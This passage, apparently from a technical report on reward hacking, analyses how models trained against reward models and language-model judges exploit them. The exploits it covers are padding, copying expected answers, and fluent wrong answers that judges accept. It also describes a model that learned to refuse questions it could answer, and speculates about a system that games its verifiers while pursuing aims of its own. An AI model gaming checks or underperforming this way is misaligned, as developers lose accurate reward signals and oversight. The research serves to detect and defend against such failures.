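Extremal failure requires unusual outputs, so a developer can look for it by comparing simple statistics of the trained assistant's outputs with those of the data the verifiers were built on. Eisenstein and colleagues did this throughout training with average length, the share of answers that match a simple pattern for lists, the amount of copied text and the share of numbers. For the tasks with preference data, they plotted these statistics next to the values for preferred and rejected answers. If the assistant's outputs fall well outside both groups, the reward model is extrapolating.

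Detecting a shift away from the verifiers' data takes few outputs. If 8% of that data are lists, a sample of 200 ordinary answers would contain about 8% lists, with a standard error of 1.9 points. A rise to 16% would be about four standard errors, and a rise to 50% more than twenty. A developer who tracks many statistics at many checkpoints needs a stricter threshold, since some will look unusual by chance.

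The original training data for a language model used as a judge are rarely available, so the developer can instead use the examples on which she checked the judge's accuracy. Those are the only outputs for which she has evidence that it works. For a hand-written test suite, she can use the drafts its authors had when they wrote the tests.

Separate statistics can miss an unusual combination of features. The Mahalanobis distance takes correlations between features into account. If ordinary outputs have mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, an output with features $s$ is at distance

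$$D(s) = \sqrt{(s-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (s-\mu)}.$$

Suppose ordinary drafts average 40 lines (standard deviation 10) and 2 comments (standard deviation 1), and the two features have a correlation of 0.8. A draft with 50 lines and 3 comments has a squared distance of 1.1. A draft with 30 lines and 3 comments has a squared distance of 10, although each feature is still only one standard deviation from its mean. If the features are jointly normal, 57% of ordinary drafts are at least as far from the mean as the 50-line draft, but only 0.7% are at least as far as the 30-line draft.

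Miao and colleagues apply this test to InfoRM's internal representation, using answers from the model before reinforcement learning as the reference. They flag an answer if they would expect fewer than, say, 1% of reference answers to be as far out, and they use the share of flagged answers to decide when to stop training. In experiments with four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, answers that GPT-4 labelled as reward hacking were consistently much further out than other answers.

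With the internal representation, the developer does not need to guess in advance that lists will be the problem, as they would with hand-picked features. InfoRM calculates the score from this representation, so a change in the answers can raise the score only by changing the representation. But Miao and colleagues did not see the same pattern of outliers in a standard reward model, so the test may not work for verifiers that a developer already has. The test also measures distance from the assistant's starting point, which may differ from the data that the verifiers learned from.

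None of these tests can distinguish harmful changes from improvements, because a better assistant also writes different answers. To find out which has happened, the developer can sort outputs by their distance from the verifiers' data and have people grade a sample at each distance. In the example with comments, the overstatement is at most 0.02 within the verifiers' range, 2 at $x=5$ and 9 at $x=10$. If the overstatement instead stays about the same at every distance, the verifiers still work on the new outputs.

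## Causal failure: changing the feature instead of the quality

Causal failure can happen even when the outputs are ordinary and the verifier makes no mistake. A draft of ordinary length and style can still get part of its score from something the assistant added only for the score. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of choosing windmill sites with a model of wind speeds. The model may be accurate, but building enough windmills in one area will change the wind.

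### Why a good verifier rewards length

Suppose that careful programmers write better date functions and also longer ones, because they handle more cases. Measure quality $q$ and length $z$ in standard deviations from the average draft, and let them correlate at $r = 0.5$. A verifier reads the code with some error, which gives it a reading $x = q + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ has variance $\tau^2 = 1$. It can also count the lines. The best linear estimate of quality from the reading and the length is

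$$\hat{q} = 0.43\,x + 0.29\,z.$$

The weight on length is $r\tau^2/(1+\tau^2-r^2)$. It falls to 0.13 if the variance of the reading error, $\tau^2$, is only 0.25, and to zero if the verifier reads quality perfectly.

On ordinary drafts, this weight makes the verifier more accurate. Its errors on those drafts don't correlate with length (least-squares errors never correlate with the inputs), so a developer who searches them for a length bias will find none. A draft that is naturally two standard deviations longer than average is on average one standard deviation better, and its expected score is also higher by 1. But if the assistant pads an average draft by the same amount, the score rises by 0.57 and the quality doesn't change.

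The same reasoning applies to a confident tone, which often accompanies knowing the answer, and to passing the visible tests, which usually accompanies correct code. Verifiers that learned from similar drafts will learn similar weights for these features, because the weights reflect a real pattern in those drafts.

### A padded draft before nine verifiers

Suppose the verifiers' weights on length average 0.3 and vary between verifiers with a standard deviation of 0.1. The assistant pads its draft by four standard deviations. Verifier $j$ then raises its score by $4w_j$, which is between 0.8 and 1.6 for about two verifiers in three. The mean rises by

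$$4\bar{w} = 1.2 \pm \frac{0.4}{\sqrt{J}}.$$

With nine verifiers the rise is 1.2, give or take 0.13. Averaging removes the variation between the weights and leaves the average weight alone.

Averaging can even make the wrong choice more likely. If an unpadded draft is 1 point better than the padded one and length is the only source of error, a single verifier drawn at random scores the padded draft higher only 69% of the time, because some verifiers give length too little weight to make up the difference. The mean of nine verifiers scores it higher 93% of the time. If the unpadded draft is 1.4 points better, averaging helps, reducing the padded draft's chance of winning from 31% to 7%.

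### Length in preference training

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the reward gained in training came from length. They used reinforcement learning to train models based on Llama 7B on three kinds of preferences: human comparisons of long answers to questions (WebGPT), technical answers ranked by upvotes (Stack), and conversational replies generated from prompts for good and bad answers (RLCD).

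They sorted the outputs from before and after training into bins 20 tokens wide and compared average rewards within each bin. Reward gained within bins cannot come from a shift to longer answers. They also trained models on length alone, with the reward

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{L} - 1\right|,$$

which is highest at a target length $L$. As a further comparison, they drew eight answers from the original model and kept the longest. Simulated annotators, built from OpenAI models, compared each result with ordinary answers from the original model.

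| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before and after training | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain within length bins | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate, longest of eight | 48% | 57% | 52% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the gain in reward came from longer answers. A larger share of the gain on Stack came from something other than length, partly because its answers were near the length limit from the start.

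A reward based only on length did about as well as the learned reward. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated annotators may themselves favour length, but that can't fully explain the result. On WebGPT, the models trained on length averaged 118 tokens and beat the longest-of-eight answers, which averaged 141. Without a KL penalty, the length-trained models wrote 167 tokens and won only 53% of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty rules out repetitive filler, so a model rewarded for length has to become more descriptive. Producing a feature directly can therefore also bring some quality, if other constraints rule out the easy ways of producing that feature.

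The preference data favoured longer answers only mildly. Always choosing the longer answer would have matched 55.7% of the preferences on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD. Yet among eight answers to the same prompt, the learned rewards correlated with length at 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67, respectively.

A weak clue can dominate a score when the verifier detects little else. In the date-function model above, the score's correlation with length is $r$ divided by the score's correlation with quality, or 0.5/0.76 = 0.66. If the verifier measures quality less accurately, this ratio approaches 1 even when $r$ is small. The WebGPT reward model was inaccurate, matching only 61.5% of human preferences. Singhal and colleagues tracked individual training pairs and found that the reward models' confidence stayed low on most of them. Where a model became confident, it mostly scored the longer answer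 higher, even in some pairs where people had preferred the shorter one.

Reward models trained on the same pairs would probably share this tendency, which fits the doubling in length that Eisenstein and colleagues saw with their ensembles. Changing the data gave mixed results. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the pairs by length, the correlation on WebGPT fell to −0.13, but accuracy also dropped to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD the correlation stayed at 0.62. Balancing worked best on Stack, where the trained model's answers shrank to 148 tokens and beat answers from standard training in 57% of comparisons.

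Another change added pairs in which an answer to the right question is preferred to an answer to a different question. This roughly halved the correlation on WebGPT and lowered it on the other two sets, with no loss of accuracy. These reward models are from 2023, so the effect sizes may not carry over to current models.

### When the assistant can reach only some verifiers

Manheim and Garrabrant remark that if a teacher changes only some of the test scores, the scores become less useful but not useless. If an ensemble's scores are bounded, we can say how much less useful they become.

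Suppose every score lies between 0 and 1, and the assistant can alter what one verifier reads without affecting the others. For example, the assistant might add a false claim to a written summary that one judge grades, while the other verifiers run the code. That judge's score can change by at most 1, so the mean of $J$ scores changes by at most $1/J$. If the assistant can alter what $m$ verifiers read, the mean changes by at most $m/J$.

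This also limits how much the assistant can sacrifice for the sake of the exploit. Write $S(y)$ for the mean score that draft $y$ would get with every reading left alone, and let $y^*$ be the draft with the highest such score. If optimisation chooses another draft $y'$ because of altered readings, then

$$S(y') + \frac{m}{J} \ \ge\ S(y^*), \qquad\text{so}\qquad S(y') \ \ge\ S(y^*) - \frac{m}{J}.$$

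When one of twenty verifiers has an altered reading, the chosen draft's honest mean is at most 0.05 below the best available. The alteration often raises the mean by less than the limit. A verifier that already gives the draft 0.7 can add only 0.3, which raises the mean of nine verifiers by about 0.03.

The limit does not stop the assistant from learning the exploit, because a false claim that doesn't lower any other score still gains $1/J$. GRPO can also enlarge this gain when the drafts in a group otherwise score the same, as in the earlier example with the word "python".

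If the scores are unbounded, a single verifier can raise the mean by any amount. The developer has to limit each score before averaging, because limiting only the mean still lets one verifier push it to the top of the range.

Rescaling also matters, because the verifier whose scores vary least on ordinary drafts can give the assistant the most leverage. Afrin and Shihab put scores on a common scale by subtracting a constant $\mu_j$ and dividing by a constant $\tau_j$. Suppose $\tau_j$ is the standard deviation of each verifier's scores. A pass rate between 0 and 1 with a standard deviation of 0.05 then spans 20 units, while a judge's grade over the same range with a standard deviation of 0.25 spans 4. In a panel of nine, altering the pass rate can move the mean by up to 2.2 units, and altering the judge's grade can move it by up to 0.44.

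### Verifiers that observe different effects

The number $m$ depends on what the verifiers observe. With drafts A and B, both judges read the test report, so an assistant that edits the test file alters all three readings. In that case $m = J$ and the limit is 1.

True quality has many effects, though. Correct code passes the visible tests, but it also passes hidden ones, agrees with a separately written date parser and draws few complaints from users. Clear code is quick for another programmer to modify. Padding the text or copying the expected answers produces only one of these effects, and the assistant would need a separate trick to produce each of the others.

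To see what this is worth, compare nine verifiers that all read the text with a panel of three, in which one reads the text and length has no effect on the other two. Padding by four standard deviations raises the first panel's mean by 1.2 and the second's by 0.4. Let the text readers have independent errors of variance 1 in addition to their response to length, and let the other two be much noisier, with a variance of 3. The panels then choose the better of two drafts, 1 point apart in quality, this often:

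| | Neither draft padded | Worse draft padded |
|---|---|---|
| Nine text readers | 98% | 34% |
| One text reader and two others | 79% | 68% |

On ordinary drafts the nine text readers are clearly the better panel, so a developer who compared the panels on those drafts would keep them. Once the assistant has learned to pad, the text readers do worse than chance.

### Training verifiers to ignore a feature

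If averaging leaves the average weight on length alone, a developer can try to reduce the weight inside each verifier. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, start from a property called counterfactual invariance. Let $T$ be a prompt with its answer and $Z$ a feature that should not matter. A reward $r$ is invariant to $Z$ if

$$r(T(z)) = r(T(z')) \quad\text{for all } z \text{ and } z',$$

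where $T(z)$ is the text as it would have been with the feature at value $z$.

Training for this directly requires pairs of texts that differ only in the feature, and these are hard to produce. (Cutting a 100-word answer to 50 words usually removes content.) Wang, Zhao and colleagues therefore train for a weaker condition, that rewards have the same distribution at every value of $Z$. They sort answers into $M$ bins by length, for example, and minimise

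$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big] + \lambda\sum_{m,m'}\text{MMD}(P_m, P_{m'}).$$

The first term is the usual loss for predicting that people prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$. The second compares the distributions of rewards in each pair of bins using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which is the largest difference between a function's average values under two distributions, over all functions in a chosen class. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty. In a second version, called conditional, the penalty applies separately to preferred and rejected answers.

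In their clearest test, they added "Yes, you are right." to the start of the preferred answer in 80% of pairs and to the rejected answer in the other 20%. They then trained Llama 3 8B with each kind of reward and drew 50 answers to each test prompt. With a standard reward model, all 50 answers contained the phrase on 92.67% of prompts. That share was 62.64% with the basic penalty and 19.78% with the conditional one.

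The prompts came from a template in which the user suggests the correct answer, so the phrase was true. The result therefore shows that the method can remove a labeled habit, but not that the model became more truthful.

In another test, Wang, Zhao and colleagues altered sets of reviews so that every positive one involved a certain topic, then trained models to classify the reviews. On restaurant reviews that mentioned price, the conditional penalty cut the measured bias from 18.88 to 0.52 and raised accuracy from 71% to 99%. On film reviews that mentioned music, it cut the bias from 13.49 to 2.86, but accuracy fell from 74% to 56%. With only two possible labels, 56% is close to chance, and a classifier that assigns labels at random has little bias. The basic penalty left a bias of 9.52 on these film reviews but raised accuracy to 88%.

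The condition itself is also a problem, because a reward that ignores padding has the same distribution at every length only if length and quality are unrelated in the data. Careful programmers break this assumption. In the date-function model, true quality ignores padding but correlates with length at 0.5, so the penalty would count against a reward that matched it exactly. Among scores unrelated to length, the one closest to quality is proportional to $q - 0.5z$, which falls when the assistant pads a draft and rises when it cuts useful lines. Wang, Zhao and colleagues found that reward models with a stronger penalty ranked shorter answers higher. They interpret this as reduced length bias, but some of it could be overcorrection. The conditional version should overcorrect less, because the answers people preferred differ less from one another in quality.

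*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) instead splits a reward model's internal representation into a causal and a non-causal part. On mathematical reasoning, the model's average reward varied little across ranges of answer length (standard deviation 0.03). This measure has the same weakness, because padding may still change a reward that is flat across ordinary answers of different lengths if longer answers in that data were better or worse for other reasons.

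Where it works, such training complements averaging. If it cut the average weight on length from 0.3 to 0.05 and left the spread between verifiers at 0.1, padding by four standard deviations would raise one verifier's score by 0.2, give or take 0.4. Averaging over nine verifiers would then reduce the variation to 0.13 but leave the average rise at 0.2. But the developer has to name the feature before training, and the assistant may find one she did not think of.

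### Changing one feature at a time

Errors on ordinary drafts may not reveal a causal weakness, so the developer has to change the feature herself and see how the score responds. Afrin and Shihab report that Akter and colleagues (2026) run such stress tests, using controlled changes to separate a verifier's sensitivity to exploitable features from its response to better content.

For the date function, she could take 100 ordinary drafts and run a script that adds comments restating the code until each draft is one standard deviation longer. The comments don't affect what the code does. The average change in verifier $j$'s score is an estimate of $w_j$. If the change varies from draft to draft with a standard deviation of 0.5, the estimate has a standard error of 0.05, which is small enough to detect a weight of 0.3.

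By testing each verifier separately, she can also predict what averaging will do. If the nine estimates cluster around 0.3, the mean will reward padding almost as reliably as any single verifier. If they scatter around zero, some verifiers reward padding and others penalize it, and most of the effect cancels in the mean.

She also needs the opposite test, which changes the content but not the feature, because a useless verifier that responded to neither change would pass the padding test. The script could swap the day and the month in each draft without changing its length. If the swap lowers the mean score by 2 points and each standard deviation of padding raises it by 0.3, about seven standard deviations of padding would offset that loss.

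*RubricRobustness* combines both kinds of change in a tool for testing language models that grade answers against expert-written criteria. It takes answers that the grader has already scored and damages them by reversing statements, removing parts or adding irrelevant text. A good grader should lower the score for reversed statements or missing parts, and should at least not raise it for irrelevant text.

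The right change depends on the feature. For visible tests, the developer can replace the dates in the tests with others of the same kind, so that code with copied answers fails but code that parses dates still passes. Tone is harder to change alone. Rewriting an answer to sound more confident can also change its claims, so someone has to check that the two versions agree. Adding comments that restate the code may make it slightly harder to read, and if it does, an unchanged score is too high.

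These tests find only the weaknesses that someone thinks to test for. The developer can look for candidates to test in the statistics used to detect extremal failure. If lists have become much more common in the assistant's answers during training, the developer can rewrite ordinary paragraphs as lists with the same content and see whether the score rises.

### Telling causal from extremal failure

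Comments can cause both failures at once. In the earlier example of extremal failure, drafts with $x$ comments per ten lines had an average quality of $x - 0.1x^2$, and the verifiers had learned a straight line of about $0.9x + 0.017$. Suppose now that part of that pattern exists because careful programmers write more comments, and that adding $x$ comments to a bare draft improves it by only $0.7x - 0.1x^2$. The overstatement then has two parts:

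$$\underbrace{(0.9x + 0.017) - (x - 0.1x^2)}_{\text{extremal}} \;+\; \underbrace{0.3x}_{\text{causal}}.$$

| Comments added per ten lines | Mean score | True quality | Extremal part | Causal part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 1.82 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 4.52 | 1.00 | 2.02 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 9.02 | −3.00 | 9.02 | 3.00 |

The causal part is already present at one comment per ten lines, well within the range of the verifiers' data. The extremal part is negligible in that range and dominates far beyond it. So the failure is causal if a small, artificial change to an ordinary draft raises the score more than the quality, and extremal if only large changes do.

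To measure the two parts separately, the developer needs people to grade two groups of drafts with the same number of comments. Drafts in the first group had that many from the start, while those in the second reached it after a script added comments. The extremal part is the amount by which the verifiers overrate the first group. The causal part is the difference in quality between the groups, provided that the script's comments are as good as the assistant's. At two comments per ten lines, for example, the average quality would be 1.6 in the first group and 1.0 in the second.

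The comparison works only where natural drafts exist. If one ordinary draft in a million has a comment on every line, the developer will not find enough to grade. She can then measure only the total overstatement of 12 points. To estimate the causal part, she would have to assume that it keeps growing at the rate she found among ordinary drafts.

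## Adversarial failure: a system that searches for what every verifier accepts

A developer can test for known features such as comments and length. But training can raise the score through any combination of changes, including thousands of tiny ones that nobody would think to list. The mean of a hundred verifiers is still a single function of the output, with its own maximum. An optimiser moves towards that maximum whether or not anything in the system intends to deceive the verifiers.

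### The largest error of an average

A linear model gives an idea of how much averaging helps against such a search. Describe an output by a list $x$ of $d$ numbers, scaled so that $x$ has length 1, and let verifier $j$ make the error

$$e_j(x) = w_j \cdot x,$$

where the $d$ weights in $w_j$ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The mean's error is $\bar{w}\cdot x$, where $\bar{w}$ is the average of the $J$ weight vectors. Each entry of $\bar{w}$ has variance $1/J$.

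On a typical output, whose numbers have nothing to do with the verifiers' weights, the mean's error has variance $1/J$ and a typical size of $1/\sqrt{J}$. This is the usual result for independent errors. The largest error occurs when $x$ points in the same direction as $\bar{w}$:

$$\max_{|x|=1} \bar{w}\cdot x = |\bar{w}| = \sqrt{\bar{w}_1^2 + \dots + \bar{w}_d^2} \approx \sqrt{d/J}.$$

With $d = 10{,}000$, a single verifier has a typical error of 1 and a largest error of 100. Averaging over $J = 100$ verifiers makes both ten times smaller, 0.1 and 10, but the largest error is still ten times a single verifier's typical error. Reducing the largest error to 1 would take 10,000 independent verifiers.

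Averaging does not reduce any component that the weight vectors share. If the errors have correlation $\rho$, the largest error is $\sqrt{d(\rho + (1-\rho)/J)}$. At Kohli's correlation of 0.391, the largest error is 63 with 100 verifiers and 62.5 with infinitely many.

The damage also depends on how much the optimiser can raise the score through real quality. Suppose that quality is linear too, $q(x) = g\cdot x$, and depends on only 100 of the 10,000 numbers, with weights of the same typical size as those in the verifiers' errors. The best possible output then has a quality of about 10. The output with the highest mean score points along $g + \bar{w}$, and its quality is about $|g|^2/\sqrt{|g|^2 + |\bar{w}|^2}$.

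| Verifiers | Typical error | Largest error | Quality of the highest-scoring output |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 100 | 1.0 |
| 100, independent | 0.1 | 10 | 7.1 |
| 100, correlated at 0.391 | 0.63 | 63 | 1.6 |

So a hundred independent verifiers would be valuable even against a complete search, although the winning score would be twice the output's quality. The correlation Kohli measured removes almost all of that benefit.

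Getting near the worst point takes a directed search. Among a million random outputs, the one that the 100 independent verifiers overrate most would have an error of only about 0.5. But an optimiser that tests one number at a time could work out the highest-scoring direction from 10,000 scores. Reinforcement learning is somewhere in between, since it uses the assistant's own samples to estimate which way the score rises.

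At the worst point, all 100 independent verifiers overrate the output by about 10, give or take 1. They disagree no more there than on a typical output, so a penalty for disagreement would not help. The lowest of the 100 scores would still be about 7.5 points too high, and an optimiser that maximised the lowest score could find an output that every verifier overrates by almost 10. The limit of $1/J$ on what one altered verifier can add does not help either, because the search affects all of them.

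A verifier left out of training can reveal the problem if its errors are independent of the others'. In that case, it would misjudge the output by about 1 point in either direction, so its score would be about 10 points below the ensemble's mean. But if all the errors correlate at 0.391, the extra verifier overrates the output by about 62 points while the ensemble overrates it by 63, and that 1-point difference is barely larger than the noise in a single score.

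### Adversarial examples in image classification

Researchers studied this problem in image classifiers before anyone trained assistants against panels of judges. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to explain why slight changes can be enough. If each of $n$ pixels changes by a small amount $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the output, and the weights have average size $m$, the output changes by $\epsilon m n$. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $m = 0.1$, changing 100 pixels shifts the output by 0.1, and changing 100,000 pixels shifts it by 100, although no single pixel changes visibly.

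Random noise of the same size has little effect because its contributions mostly cancel, so training on noisy images gave almost no protection against adversarial examples. One network for handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of adversarial examples. Versions trained with random noise still misclassified 86% to 90%, but training on adversarial examples cut the rate to 17.9%. Testing a panel of verifiers on randomly varied drafts may likewise reveal little about its worst case.

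Researchers dispute how far the linear explanation applies to real networks. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) partly supports it by proving that, for many standard designs, vulnerability at the start of training grows with the square root of the input dimension. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports evidence against it, finding that networks were less linear in adversarial directions than in random ones. The formula $\sqrt{d/J}$ is therefore an illustration and cannot predict the errors of actual judges, especially since their input is text, which changes in whole words. A mean has a highest point of its own whether or not the judges are linear.

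Adversarial examples also transfer between models. A search for images that fool one classifier often finds images that also fool classifiers with different architectures or training data. Goodfellow and colleagues list model averaging among the techniques that do not significantly reduce networks' vulnerability to adversarial examples. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and Papernot (2017) trained a classifier on perturbations computed for other models. This made it much more robust to transferred examples, whereas simpler adversarial training had left networks open to them.

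*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) examines whether combining several weak defences produces a strong one. One combined detector had been right 99.74% of the time against a static adversary, which is unaware of the defence. Adaptive adversaries, which know the defence and tailor their inputs to it, defeated that detector and the two other combinations tested. One of these joined three separate detectors, and fooling all three took hardly more distortion than fooling the strongest one alone. The paper suggests this may be because inputs that fool one detector can also fool the others.

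Their attacker knew every parameter of the classifier and its defences, whereas an assistant in training usually gets only a score. The result therefore shows that inputs close to ordinary ones can fool a whole panel, but not that training will find such inputs.

### Training against language-model judges

In the experiment by Rentschler and Roberts described earlier, training produced wrong answers that most of the four averaged judges accepted. They had also trained the same model against various judges separately. With Gemma 3 and with SmolLM3, which was also on the four-judge panel, accuracy on grade-school mathematics peaked and then began to fall, which suggests that the model had started to exploit those judges. Rentschler and Roberts compare averaging to polling a group of people, which reduces noise but cannot fully remove a bias the people share.

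They also added the correct answer to the judge's prompt for a fraction of the training problems. Accuracy remained stable throughout long training when 10% of problems included the answer, and fell only slightly when 1% did. Rentschler and Roberts believe that the known answers anchor what the judge counts as correct.

The logarithmic reward may be another reason why so few answers were enough. Suppose adding a stock phrase to a wrong solution raises the judge's probability of "Yes" from 90% to 99%, which gains about 0.1 per problem. If a judge that can see the correct answer gives the same solution a probability of 0.1%, the solution loses nearly 7, which cancels the phrase's gains on about 70 problems. The losses far exceed the gains if 10% of problems have known answers, but are slightly smaller than the gains if only 1% do.

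In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) studied single judges in more detail, training two small Qwen2.5 models on grade-school math in 12 combinations of model and judge. The judges accepted more answers after training in all 11 combinations where he recorded acceptance rates, but average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than 4 percentage points. With a 1-billion-parameter OLMo judge, acceptance of the smaller model's answers rose from 62% to 100% while its accuracy fell from 33% to 2%. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, acceptance rose from 47% to 58% and accuracy stayed at 33%.

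The judges did not cause all of the missing improvement. When Wang rewarded the models for correct answers instead, the smaller one still made no clear gain on new problems, although the larger one gained 5 points.

The answers that fooled the judges were mostly fluent solutions with a mistake in them. In one, the model correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. In another set of runs, answers that fooled the judge averaged 186 tokens and the others 183. A developer looking for unusual lengths or formats, as they would to detect extremal failure, would probably have missed these answers. The clearer sign is that the judges accept more answers while accuracy on problems with known solutions stays flat or falls.

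Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training were fooled less (rank correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Even among judges of similar size (7 or 8 billion parameters), training closed anywhere from 37% to 85% of the gap between the initial rate at which the judge accepted wrong answers and 100%. So replacing a weak verifier with a better one can limit the damage even if the verifiers still share some errors.

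### Lenient and strict errors

A mean gives equal weight to errors of +1 and −1, but they affect training differently because optimisation moves towards outputs that the verifiers overrate and away from those they underrate. The assistant learns to write more drafts like a bad one that scores too high, but it can often replace a good draft that scores too low with a different good one.

Arunkumar and colleagues measured this difference in their experiment on access rules, where a program could compute the true score of every explanation. They degraded the verifier in seven ways, such as ignoring unnecessary reasons, misreading citations at random or using an outdated set of rules. Before training, they measured each verifier's selection error $s$, the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations (a tie counts as half). The damage from training, meaning the true score lost compared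 with training on the exact verifier, then roughly followed

$$\text{damage} \approx \beta\, s\, u.$$

The factor $u$ is the share of training steps in which the rewards within a group differed, since the model learns nothing from a group with equal rewards. The slope $\beta$ was 1.81 for lenient verifiers, which overrated explanations on average, and 0.77 for strict ones, which underrated them. With $s = 0.2$ and $u = 0.9$, a lenient verifier would lower the true score by 0.33 points and a strict one by 0.14.

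Lenient verifiers therefore did 2.3 times as much damage for the same selection error (95% interval 1.7 to 7.3). A second implementation gave a ratio of 3.2, but with an interval from 1.0 to 10.5. The fit comes from 13 runs on one narrow task, and the absolute amounts of damage did not replicate.

Verifiers that were too strict but mostly preserved the ranking did almost no harm. Models trained on verifiers with one rule missing reached true scores of 0.875 and 0.840, even though those verifiers underrated their explanations by more than 0.3. Models trained on the exact verifier reached 0.838 and 0.905.

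This means an ensemble's average error of zero can be misleading. Suppose judge A overrates padded drafts by 2 points, judge B underrates terse drafts by 2 points, and both kinds are equally common. The average error of their mean score is zero, but that score still overrates padded drafts by 1 point, and training can make those drafts more common. The two errors would cancel only if they fell on the same drafts. A developer should therefore record lenient and strict errors separately for each kind of output.

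Arunkumar and colleagues recommend erring on the strict side. One way is to require every verifier to accept an answer. If nine independent verifiers each wrongly accept 10% of bad answers and wrongly reject 10% of good ones, all nine will accept about one in a billion bad answers, but only 39% of good ones. How much this matters depends on which good answers they reject.

*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* reports a case where strict judging did a lot of harm. Liang Yue and Eric Vance trained models to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned a reward of 1, a rejected answer 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. The 750 training questions included 17 about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. A Llama model answered 12 of these correctly, but a judge with a strict threshold rejected 11 of those correct answers.

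After training, the model refused to answer 98% of new questions about such capitals that it had answered correctly before. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", it got 94% of the refused capitals right, so it had not forgotten the answers. The loss did not show up in overall accuracy or the overall refusal rate.

A panel did not help, because the judges tended to reject the same correct answers. When one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of three other judges also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. A majority vote of five equally strict judges rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 correct training answers, and the two models trained on its verdicts refused to name 85% and 95% of the capitals they could name before.

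Judges' mistakes in accepting individual wrong answers had much less effect on new questions. Judges accepted wrong answers from the models they had trained more often than other judges did, by 34 percentage points on the training questions but only 3 points on new ones. The models had mostly memorised wrong answers to specific questions. However, models trained by lenient judges did not learn when to say "I don't know".

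Arunkumar and colleagues also cite work by Mitsuhashi and colleagues in which random wrong rejections did more damage than random wrong acceptances on school mathematics, so strict errors are not always safer. How far an error spreads seems to depend largely on whether the model can tie it to a general pattern. Padding works on any draft, and "capital of a former state" describes a whole kind of question, but a wrong answer to one question gives the model nothing to repeat elsewhere.

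### Whether a trained model is an adversary

A model in ordinary training may have no information about its verifiers, so it fits the cobra effect better than Campbell's law. In one version of the cobra effect that Manheim and Garrabrant describe, the pressure to score well is enough to cause extremal failure or worsen regressional failure, even if the agent doesn't change any causal link.

Exploitation without any intent can be fairly predictable. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied 14 kinds of worthless answer that judges sometimes accept. They defined a pattern's exposure as

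$$\text{exposure} = N \times \text{propensity} \times \text{false-positive rate},$$

where $N$ is the number of answers per training step, propensity is the share of answers in which the model already produces the pattern, and the false-positive rate is how often the judge accepts it. Exposure is the expected number of rewards the pattern earns per step when training starts.

With 256 answers per step, a pattern that makes up 1% of answers and gets past the judge 90% of the time has an exposure of 2.3. A pattern that makes up 2% and gets past 60% of the time has an exposure of 3.1, so it should take hold first, although the judge rejects it more often. In the 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the pattern with the highest exposure always took hold first, while the pattern with the highest false-positive rate did so in only six. Lyu and colleagues recorded their predictions for ten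 further runs before training, and nine were right.

The experiments used one judge at a time, but the formula suggests what averaging would do. Suppose only one of nine verifiers ever accepts the second pattern, while all nine accept the first one 90% of the time. Averaging cuts the second pattern's exposure from 3.1 to 0.34 and leaves the first pattern's at 2.3. In the main runs, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold within 300 steps, and the step at which exploitation began was roughly inversely proportional to exposure. Averaging would therefore delay the exploitation of one verifier's quirk, and the system would probably first exploit the weakness that all nine share.

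The delay could be shorter on hard problems, where GRPO can magnify a small reward. Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation only on hard problems, where the advantage for an accepted worthless answer was about 2.6 times as large as on easy ones.

In six runs, a second pattern took hold after the first, and each time the judge accepted the second more often. Once one exploit makes up most of a group, only a pattern more likely to be accepted still gets an above-average reward. If this carries over to ensembles, longer training will favour patterns that more of the verifiers accept.

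Such a search is limited to what the model already produces. Before Lyu and colleagues added the patterns in fine-tuning, only 19 of 174,760 answers contained any of them. Training without that addition led to no exploitation within 300 steps. A small model in a short run may therefore stay far from the linear worst case.

A system that knows how it is scored can work out what the verifiers are likely to accept and write it at the first attempt, without first finding an exploit by chance. How often a pattern appeared in the past then no longer predicts which weakness the system will exploit. This resembles He and colleagues' adaptive adversary, except that the system may have to guess how the verifiers work. The coding agents in *The Verification Horizon* that reason about hidden tests already use some of this knowledge, though that alone does not establish that they have aims of their own.

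A system with such aims also does not need to reach the highest score. In the linear model, suppose its aim is perpendicular to the direction that raises the mean score. An output with 90% of the highest possible score can still achieve 44% of the maximum for the system's own aim, and an output with 99% can still achieve 14%, since $\sqrt{1 - 0.99^2} = 0.14$. The number of verifiers does not affect these figures, because the mean score constrains the output in only one direction.

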